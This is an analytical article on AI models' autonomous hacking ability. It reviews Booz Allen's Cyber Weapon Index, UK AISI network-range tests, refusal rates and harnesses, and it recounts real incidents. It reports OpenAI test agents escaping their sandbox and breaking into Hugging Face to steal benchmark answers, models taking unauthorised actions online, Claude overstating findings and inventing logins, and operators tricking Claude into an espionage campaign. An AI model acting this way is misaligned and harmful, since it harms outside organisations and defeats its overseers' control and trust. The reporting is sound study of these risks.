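Booz Allen published almost nothing else about this experiment. It does not describe the harness or give Sonnet's score with it. It also does not say how many attempts Sonnet had, whether Sonnet started with a stolen login, or how close a model must come to "rival" another. Elsewhere the company writes that supporting software closed the gap for "less-capable models", but Sonnet is the only one it names. It calls this software "relatively simple" there, but refers to a "strong harness" a paragraph later. The difference matters because many more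 criminals could build a simple harness than a sophisticated one.

The Next Web described the result as "a gap of 67 points closed by plumbing". The 67 points are the difference between the two models' scores when each worked alone (80 − 13). The harness would have closed that gap only if it had raised Sonnet's score to 80, and Booz Allen reports no such score.

The harness may also have affected only half of the index. Booz Allen discusses the harness in connection with taking over the network, and Sonnet scored zero for finding flaws. If the harness had raised Sonnet's KCAS from 27 to Mythos's 86 and left its VRS at zero, Sonnet's CWI would be 43. That would put it fourth in the September ranking, still 37 points behind Mythos.

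### Why a harness helps on a long task

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a long intrusion can produce more than that. An intruder at the accountancy firm might learn something on the receptionist's computer that becomes useful only a hundred commands later. A harness can store such facts and return them to the model when it needs them. In *Mythos*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, O'Connor and Roccia count the everyday programming assistants Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as harnesses because they write files to keep track of their work and repeat a test until it meets a set condition.

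Feedback and recovery matter because small failures add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If a single mistake ends the attempt, the model will finish about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Suppose instead that a harness detects each failure and gives the model one more try, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the same model finishes the task about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), almost seven times as often.

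These figures are illustrative and assume that a second try has an independent chance of success. That is reasonable for a mistyped command, but less so for the model in Booz Allen's vulnerability test that examined the right component and judged it safe, because it might well make the same judgement again. A harness should therefore help most when a model has the necessary skills but applies them unreliably.

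Experience with cheaper models also suggests that more time and better software help little until a model is capable enough to use them. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports on tests by XBOW, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws. Albert Ziegler, its head of AI, said that cheaper models can now overtake the leading ones because users can afford to run them for longer. He said this did not work half a year earlier because an open model on a long task "would just get lost".

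### Other evidence on harnesses

XBOW's results also show the value of feedback from a live system. GPT-5.5 found more when it could interact with a running website but not read its source code than the older GPT-5 did when it could read the code. Because GPT-5.5 is a newer model, the whole difference can't be attributed to feedback. That problem doesn't affect the comparison for Mythos Preview, where the same model did much worse without access to the live site.

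Anthropic tested whether the way agents work together affects their results by having them look for flaws in 15 open-source projects, using Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. According to Johnson, agents that worked separately found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 and used 27 million. The second group found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens. Part of the gain could still come from the extra tokens, because the number of flaws found doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to token use.

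The closest published parallel to the Sonnet result is *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, an April 2026 paper that O'Connor and Roccia cite. In that study, a mid-tier open-weight model in a harness that coordinates several agents found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Google confirmed two critical ones. The model was searching for flaws rather than breaking into a network, but the software was real and anybody can download the model.

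Aisle, a security company, combines commercial models with open models that it has trained further. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports the company's claim that its harness can search well-protected code at a fraction of the cost of relying on a frontier model alone.

O'Connor and Roccia conclude that the harness matters more than the model, though they disclose that they had not used Mythos. On ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working attacks, Mythos succeeded in 157 of 898 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120. They write that "a bit more engineering" would close this gap, but they cite no test in which it did. More usefully, they observe that most security experiments with Mythos have used a harness, so much of its reputation already comes from the model and software together.

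### Is the system the unit of risk?

Booz Allen wrote in its press release, "The model is no longer the unit of risk. The system is." By "system" it means the model together with its harness, its tools and its freedom to act. The report is milder, saying that the system is "increasingly" the real unit of risk and that a harness can matter "as much as—or more than" the model.

The milder version is easier to defend. If a model can be nearly harmless alone but dangerous with added software, testing the model alone will miss the danger. An organisation that approves a model based on that test may be approving something quite different from what its staff, or an attacker, will run.

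To show that the harness matters more than the model, however, Booz Allen would have to compare several models using the same harness. It has published results for Mythos alone, Sonnet alone and Sonnet with a harness, though it described the last in a single word. It has published no result for Mythos with a harness. Even that result might not reveal much, since Mythos already took over the network in every attempt when it had a login. A weaker model has far more room to improve on such a test, so the harness will tend to appear to close the gap between models. On a harder network, Mythos might again do better.

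For the same reason, The Next Web's headline claim that the software "erased" the ranking goes too far. The Sonnet result doesn't change the scores for models working alone, but it limits what we can conclude from them. Sonnet's score of 13, for example, doesn't mean that an attacker could do little with it. We also don't know whether the order would change if every model had the same harness, because Sonnet overtook models that had none. The scores are best read as minimums, which may be much too low for some models and about right for others.

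Sonnet may also be an unusual case. The harness may have given it back the kind of tools its developer trained it to use. Sonnet may also have held back from some tasks when it worked alone. Booz Allen warns that a model that refuses an attack in one configuration may carry it out in another, but does not say whether this happened with Sonnet. If it did, some of the improvement would come from fewer refusals rather than greater ability.

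These doubts also apply to Booz Allen's most worrying inference. The company says its results "strongly suggest" that fully capable combinations of a harness and a Chinese or open-weight model already exist, though it admits that it does not know how far such models would get with a well-designed harness. Six Chinese models outscored Sonnet in the network test when they worked alone, so if software could lift Sonnet to Mythos's level, it might well lift some of them too. But they might not gain as much as Sonnet did, especially if something specific to Sonnet caused its low score. The company could have settled the question by running GLM-5.2 with the harness it had already built.

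Booz Allen also sees an advantage for defenders, since organisations can control a harness's design, tools and permissions even when they cannot change the model. That control covers only the agents an organisation runs itself, so it does not help against intruders, who choose their own harness.

Booz Allen's complaint that developers' own evaluations measure only the model was already out of date for at least one developer. The day after Booz Allen's report appeared, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rated the model's cyber ability as "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale, and defined that level by what Astra can do "with the right tools and access".

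### One model refuses and another complies

Safeguards can change a result as much as software can. Booz Allen asked two OpenAI models to carry out the same attack while avoiding detection. The general model refused, and a version tuned for security work did it. Booz Allen does not name the models, but the only OpenAI models in its table are GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the refusal that Booz Allen quotes, the general model lists stealing credentials among the things it would not help with. The Next Web incorrectly wrote that the model declined because it had no credentials.

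This example involves two models and one task, so it does not prove Booz Allen's point that "the same model" behaves differently depending on how a task reaches it. It shows that two products differ, which OpenAI intended. OpenAI trains its cyber models to refuse less and offers them only to users it has vetted.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published three weeks before Booz Allen's report, shows how large the difference is. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for help with advanced security work, such as gaining higher permissions or bypassing a login:

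| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Approved defenders use Sol without the separate filters that screen other customers' requests. Removing those filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the refusals must come from the model's own training.

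The figures measure willingness, and the models rank differently on ability. GPT-5.5-Cyber completes far more of these requests than Sol but ranked below it on Booz Allen's index. OpenAI also compared the version of Sol for approved defenders with the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, the benchmark government testers used for Kimi K3. Sol did better under the standard limit on attempt length, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit.

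GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.5 percent for Sol, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). But the version OpenAI released refuses to write working attacks, although it does review and repair code. A tester with ordinary access could therefore record a failure on a task the model is able to do.

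### What a refusal does to a score

Suppose Mythos had refused every attack on the network and Booz Allen had counted this as no progress. Its KCAS would have been zero and its CWI (74 + 0) / 2 = 37, level with GLM-5.2 in sixth place, even though its ability was the same. A refusal partway through an intrusion would be even harder to spot, because in the table it would look the same as getting stuck.

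Some safeguards send a request to a different model instead of blocking it. When O'Connor and Roccia tried Fable, a public Anthropic model about as capable as Mythos but with stricter safeguards, even minor security questions could cause the service to switch to the less capable Opus. A tester who missed the switch would attribute Opus's results to Fable.

This became a practical problem for the index in the autumn. In its October update, Booz Allen reported that every US "frontier provider" it had tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. That description cannot include Nvidia, which releases open-weight models. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 refused to attack because Booz Allen lacked a privileged account or the provider did not offer one.

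Grok-4.5 took control of the network in the first round, so a low attack score for its successor would be weak evidence that xAI's models had become less capable. The results for American models now depend partly on which companies have given Booz Allen special access, and Booz Allen has not published a list of them.

Such access has become common. xAI (2025) had already reserved the right to let trusted users, including outside safety auditors, make requests that its models otherwise refuse. Google launched a restricted security version of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the day of Booz Allen's report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals. Developers offer it partly because safeguards also obstruct defenders, many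 of whom have met high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The restrictions have little effect on one half of the index, because models that would not attack the network still helped Booz Allen look for flaws in compiled software. Developers have a reason to allow this, since a defender must find a flaw before repairing it, but an attacker can use the same answer. A provider that blocks only the attack therefore still gives some help to a person who can carry it out by other means.

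None of these restrictions applies to a model on the attacker's own hardware. Booz Allen makes this point about GLM-5.3-Flash, a newer Chinese model that carried out attacks in the October tests. An attacker can also run it with a harness of their choice, and Booz Allen has still not published a test of that combination.

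## Do independent tests agree, and would the result hold against a defended company?

Almost five months before Booz Allen, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI model had taken over a simulated company network on its own. In AISI's April 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on the network, called The Last Ones, in three of ten runs. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the attack.

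The AI Security Institute reported at the time that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in all, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the older model's average.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in six of ten attempts. Chance could explain some of this improvement. If the two versions' nine successes had been spread at random across their 20 attempts, the newer version would have had at least six about 18 percent of the time.

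Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office technology, so AISI learned little from that failure about the model's skill with industrial equipment. The attack has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Models completed a 32-step attack before this one, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

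OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, while AISI's later account reported three of ten. With so few attempts, a difference of one success means very little.

Two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, soon came close to completing the whole attack in The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Booz Allen found a much larger difference between them, with network scores of 86 for Mythos and 53 for Sol. The Last Ones may have become too easy to separate the best models. Safeguards could also have held Sol back in Booz Allen's tests, where OpenAI's general model refused at least one attack.

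### A network with no planted way in

AISI's newest results, published on 1 December, come from a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had built a weak route into its earlier ranges for the models to find. It built none into Zero Energy, so it did not know in advance whether there was a way to take over the network.

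Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers worked out how somebody might attack it and planned the defences accordingly.

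GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

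AISI published the number of runs, so readers can estimate that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78 percent (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). They cannot make a similar estimate for Claude Mythos on Booz Allen's network.

Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Booz Allen looks for this kind of creativity only in its vulnerability tests, but AISI saw it during an intrusion. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

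AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the models beat it the first time AISI used it. Some news coverage set those five months against GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run of just over five hours. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it, so it doesn't measure how human attackers would have done.

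AISI has tested two of the same models as Booz Allen on Zero Energy, a network AISI considers hard, and its results agree fairly well with Booz Allen's. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over either Zero Energy or Booz Allen's network. GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy in every completed run, and Sanabria reads Booz Allen's 9 September update to mean that only Astra and Mythos passed its network test reliably. AISI has not yet tested Mythos on Zero Energy, though it plans to test models from other developers.

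### How the tests differ

| | Cyber Weapon Index | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | A stolen login in one test, none in the other | Already inside the network | Partly inside the network, without a login |
| Size | Not published | Small network, 32 steps | Smaller than most company networks |
| Token limit or cost | Neither published | Up to 100 million tokens per run | Median cost of $168 or $429 per takeover, depending on the model |
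| Runs per model | More than one, number not published | 10 for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 12 for each Astra model |
| Defences | Sensors, with no account of blocking or response | No defensive tools or defenders | Automated controls, no security team |
| Who pays for the test | A company that sells counter-AI | The UK government | The UK government |

Booz Allen's test adds most by including a version without a stolen login, in which the model has to break in. AISI's earlier ranges begin "at the point of initial network access", so the model does not have to break in, which makes them closer to Booz Allen's version with a stolen login.

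AISI seems to have wanted a more demanding start for Zero Energy, but a mistake in its network setup let the models reach more of the internal systems than it intended, although they still had no login. AISI treats the results as if the attacker already had a foothold. In the next version, it will test starts from outside and inside the network separately. Until then, Booz Allen's report that Mythos got in from outside and took control has no direct equivalent in AISI's results.

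AISI belongs to a government department and does not sell a defensive product, so it has less to gain than Booz Allen from an alarming result. But it depends on AI developers for early access to their models and for versions without safeguards, such as the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra that it tested in November. Its partner SpecterOps also has a commercial interest in this kind of testing. The firm's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios to other customers and quotes AISI's thanks for its work.

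### What does "defended" mean?

The main objection to all these tests is that a real company might notice the attack and stop it. AISI raised this itself in April. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Booz Allen calls its target a "live, defended Active Directory network". Sanabria found the method unclear on this point and assumed that, as in other cyber benchmarks, there were no security controls and nobody was trying to stop the attacks. If he is right, Booz Allen must be using "defended" in a weak sense.

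"Defended" can cover very different levels of protection. Suppose an intruder is using the receptionist's computer at the accountancy firm at three on a Saturday morning. Sensors might record that the computer is contacting unfamiliar servers. Security software might also block the connection or lock the receptionist's account. An analyst on the night shift might see the alert, disconnect the computer and look for anything else the intruder has touched. If the firm has only the sensors, the record may help staff investigate on Monday, but it won't stop the intruder over the weekend.

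The intrusion-detection sensors that Booz Allen used to check its results record suspicious activity and raise alerts, but they do not stop the activity by themselves. Booz Allen does not say whether any software blocked the models, whether anybody read the alerts during an attack, or whether a model lost points for triggering them. On the index's current web page, Booz Allen calls the setting a "controlled network environment" and again mentions the sensors only as a way to verify results.

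The network may have had more protection than Sanabria assumed. One OpenAI model refused and another carried out an attack that came with a "stealth/evasion mandate", which would have been a strange instruction if nothing on the network could detect the models. But sensors alone would explain the instruction. Booz Allen does not say whether the other models had to avoid detection or whether this task counted towards the index.

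Other results suggest that any blocking tools were not very effective, at least at the edge of the network. About 12 of the 18 models reliably got in without a login, so roughly three must have come from the bottom half of the ranking. A company with defences no better than these might have good reason to worry, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing what the models had to get past.

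Zero Energy provides better evidence about automated defenses. According to Thesis9, the network had automated security controls and followed many standard defensive practices, and both Astra models still took it over. This weakens the argument that AI attackers succeed only on unprotected networks. It does not show that AI attackers could get past every commercial security product, or that Mythos could have taken over the same network.

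Neither Zero Energy nor The Last Ones had human defenders who could respond to an attack. Booz Allen has not described any in its index tests either, and it probably used none, since it ran the tests to see how far models could get "autonomously". Its trials of deceptive defences were separate experiments, so they do not show whether the index results would hold against human defenders.

### What a security team could change

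The time an intrusion takes matters much more when someone is monitoring the network. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours. A competent security team at the accountancy firm would have had most of a day to notice the faster model and almost two days to notice the slower one. But GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to finish overnight while the office is empty. Booz Allen has not published any times, so readers cannot tell how long a security team would have had to notice an attack on its network.

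Defenders could also make later attempts harder. An attacker who fails on an unattended network can try again under the same conditions, but a security team that finds the intruder can reset the stolen password and close the route. Success rates from separate runs on a freshly restored network therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve by returning to the same company. They are a better guide to how an attacker would do against many different companies.

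*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a paper on testing AI attackers, measures the effect of active defence directly. It criticises conventional ranges because their machines change only when the attacker does something. On such ranges, the attackers' success rates were between 41 and 100 percent, depending on the scenario. The researchers then compared attackers on the same scenarios with and without active defenders, so that the difference would come from the defence. The defenders were also AI agents, so both sides should get better as models improve, and the test may stay difficult for longer than Zero Energy did.

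Booz Allen could make a similar comparison on its existing network by running Mythos with the sensors only, then with blocking tools, and then with a security team on duty. This would show how much each form of defence helped. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy has stronger controls than The Last Ones, but it does not yet have a security team defending it.

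### Is the attack too expensive to matter?

Sanabria also complained that the costs were missing, since a five-figure bill might deter attackers. AISI's figures suggest that cost is no longer much of an obstacle to attackers using the best models. The median takeover of Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and the cheapest run cost an estimated $50. At the median cost, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for almost 60 takeovers with GPT-6.2 Astra.

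Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour (median cost divided by median time), so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. If later models are faster and prices stay about the same, the cost of an intrusion should continue to fall.

These estimates cover only the use of the model. An attacker might also have to build a harness, choose targets, buy stolen logins and turn the access into money. AISI also tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so a criminal could not buy the same service from OpenAI at the same price. We can't infer what Booz Allen spent on Mythos from these figures, because its test used a different model on a different network. The estimates do counter the general objection that a complete autonomous intrusion must be too expensive to be practical.

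Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can do the whole job, because they prefer easy money. For the same reason, he doubts most of them need AI to discover new flaws while old ones still earn them enough. This makes the half of Booz Allen's index about network attacks more relevant to ordinary crime than the half about vulnerability research.

### How realistic are the targets?

The lack of a security team makes these tests easier than an attack on a well-run company, but some of the other simplifications make them harder. Zero Energy has no cloud systems and no real users, so the model has less to navigate but also fewer ways in. For example, it can't trick an employee into opening an attachment.

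The models on Zero Energy had no internet access either, though a real attacker would. AISI had allowed it in some earlier tests to match an attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it introduced tighter controls after agents in one evaluation acted against real people. Testers may therefore have to accept somewhat less realistic conditions to avoid harming anyone. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

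Results are more mixed in tests that use real systems. Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges of varying difficulty based on such systems. Astra solved 86 of them (38 percent), a large improvement over the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved. It still failed most of the challenges, even though it took over Zero Energy in every completed run.

AISI has also tested several frontier models on a copy of one of its own systems, with the same detection systems and defences as the live version. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing. The copy is more like a real organisation's systems than a purpose-built range is, but finding a weakness is only one part of an intrusion.

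*When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article about using frontier AI to defend the government's own networks, warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. That caution also applies to tests of AI attackers. Sanabria suggests asking penetration testers, the specialists whom companies pay to break into their networks, how close AI is to replacing them.

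Even so, an attacker does not need to break into a well-defended company if there are enough weakly defended ones. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, vulnerable networks on its own once it had access. Sanabria noted that most of the companies criminals compromise have simple Microsoft networks. Many of these companies have nobody watching for alerts at night, so a test without a security team may be fairly realistic for them.

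Organisations that run critical infrastructure can have weak defences too, not just small businesses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once had its specialists carry out a simulated attack on one. CISA wrote in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, its account of the exercise, that expecting owners and operators to maintain sophisticated defensive skills "creates undue risk". It wants software manufacturers to take on more of the work, for example by eliminating default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity for powerful accounts.

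On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This can be true for a company with good defences even if an AI model could not yet take over its network, because the company might face more attacks or have less time to respond to each one.

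Booz Allen goes further, writing that the abilities it measured put "even our most critical national security systems at risk". The argument about weak targets cannot support this claim, because it applies only to poorly defended victims. Some national security systems may well be badly protected, but the important ones presumably have people who watch for intruders and respond to them. Booz Allen has not published an index result from a network with such a team.

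## Have AI systems carried out such intrusions outside tests?

Booz Allen opens its report with three events from outside its own tests: an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and attacks on an Asian government that came to light in mid-August. It makes the claim that an AI "autonomously completed the cyber kill chain in the real world" only about the Hugging Face intrusion. It describes the other two more carefully, but it presents all three as steps in one progression, so a reader could easily apply the claim to each of them.

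### The 2025 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is Anthropic's first-hand account of the campaign, which it detected in mid-September 2025. A group that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored was using Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

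The operators had falsely presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, collected logins, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data by its value for espionage. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen logins on further systems and decided which data to keep. According to Guru and colleagues, a person directed the final download.

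Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was divided. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to 20 minutes. The human therefore contributed about 1 to 14 percent of the working time, but made the decisions to attack and to steal, and so may still have controlled the operation.

The operators also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting logins that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The same weakness led Booz Allen to score models from network logs instead of the models' own reports.

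Booz Allen's description of the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI" is fair if it refers to the amount of work, but not if it means that Claude completed the kill chain autonomously, since people had to approve the critical steps. The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and outsiders cannot check it without the underlying records.

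### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it reported an intrusion that its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company said the intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials, and had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. It did not yet know whose AI system it was. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

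Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse, to measure their full ability, and had tried to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them.

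According to a later technical report from OpenAI, AI agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got the equivalent of administrator access to one connected group of servers.

Booz Allen's claim fits this event much better than it fits the espionage campaign. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or guided them once they had started, whereas people at least chose the target in the index tests. The agents found the logins they needed on the public internet, without help like the stolen login supplied in Booz Allen's credentialed test.

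Booz Allen attributes the intrusion to "an AI model", but OpenAI had already said in July that more than one model was involved. Many agents in separate test runs contributed, using an improvised message board to share logins and discoveries. For example, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins and posted them for the others. By contrast, Booz Allen reports that Claude Mythos went through all the stages by itself.

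The agents also took over only parts of Hugging Face's systems, a much less complete takeover than Booz Allen's test network might suggest. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models did obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database, which was the aim of the attack, so in that sense they completed the chain.

The agents acted autonomously, but people had a chance to stop them. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it had identified and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by exploiting a different flaw.

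The intrusion also provides some evidence of how autonomous attackers fare against a company with people defending it, which the index tests do not show. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected the agents, and its staff shut them out, but by then the agents had been inside for a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response had been too slow. OpenAI's own security team noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

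When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that came sixth in Booz Allen's ranking. The models that attacked Hugging Face had been running with reduced safeguards.

### The attacks on Taiwan

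Booz Allen does not name the Asian government, but its description matches Taiwan. On 12 August, the Israeli security company Dream described a July campaign, and the Financial Times identified Taiwan as the victim. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that foreign hackers had attacked government agencies with the help of AI agents.

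*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (Liu) reports Dream's finding that, over four days, a system coordinating up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records. The agents also scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Dream's published findings do not establish that the agents got into any of these organizations, though some coverage counts them as further victims.

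Accounts agree less on how autonomous the attack was. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, called it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry said it combined manual operations with AI agents. Dream called it "near-autonomous", according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Dream wrote that the system could adapt during the operation without human help, but that building such a system took careful adjustment.

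Two outside experts stressed the role people played in the attack. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, said in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* that before it began, humans had chosen the targets, set the objectives, assembled the system and reportedly persuaded the model that it was carrying out an authorised test. Cris Thomas of Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter, "There's still a human in there somewhere."

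By that standard, though, Booz Allen's own tests were not autonomous either. It is more useful to ask whether anyone stepped in during the attack. The ministry's reference to manual operations suggests that someone did, but the ministry has not said at which stages. Dream reconstructed the campaign from nearly 1,400 files it found online and declined to share them with Reuters, so outsiders cannot determine this.

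The attacker's identity is also uncertain. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry did not disclose where the attack came from. Dream named no group, although its researchers noted that internal communications were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Booz Allen is suitably cautious in writing that "suspected" Chinese actors had "reportedly" used autonomous capabilities. It does not claim that the AI completed the kill chain, which the public evidence would not support.

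In a newer case, the New York Times reported on 4 December that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the tool can automate attacks and lets hackers move quickly from one organisation to the next. This is not yet evidence of autonomy, because a program under close human supervision could do the same. The targets still make this potentially the most serious of the cases, and it is relevant to Booz Allen's warning about national security systems.

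### Models that entered real systems during tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It added a fourth incident on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth incident, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others.

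Anthropic explains in its September assessment that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had broken out of their test environments to reach the internet. Attacking a real company after mistaking it for a practice target is a different error from seeking out a real company to attack. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because its own models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

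The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So a test can affect outsiders even without a configuration mistake or an escape.

It may make no difference to the victim whether an intruding model strayed from a test or was run by a criminal, but the two risks have different causes and call for different remedies. Hugging Face had to replace its credentials and rebuild machines, as it would have after a criminal attack, and at first it could not tell which it was dealing with. When a model strays during a test, the developer owns the computers it runs on, keeps a record of what it did and can switch it off. Isolating the model better, monitoring it more closely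 and stopping the run when it looked suspicious would have prevented much of the harm to Hugging Face. Defences on the victim's network matter much more against a criminal, who wants the attack to succeed, will try again if it fails, and may run the model where no developer can see it.

The test incidents show what models can do to real systems when their safeguards are reduced, but not that criminals can do the same today. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated. Booz Allen opens its report by using the intrusion to show how far AI attackers had advanced since the espionage campaign, although no attacker directed the intrusion. Later in the report, it recognises the difference and tells defenders to prepare for agents that exceed their mission as well as for deliberate attacks.

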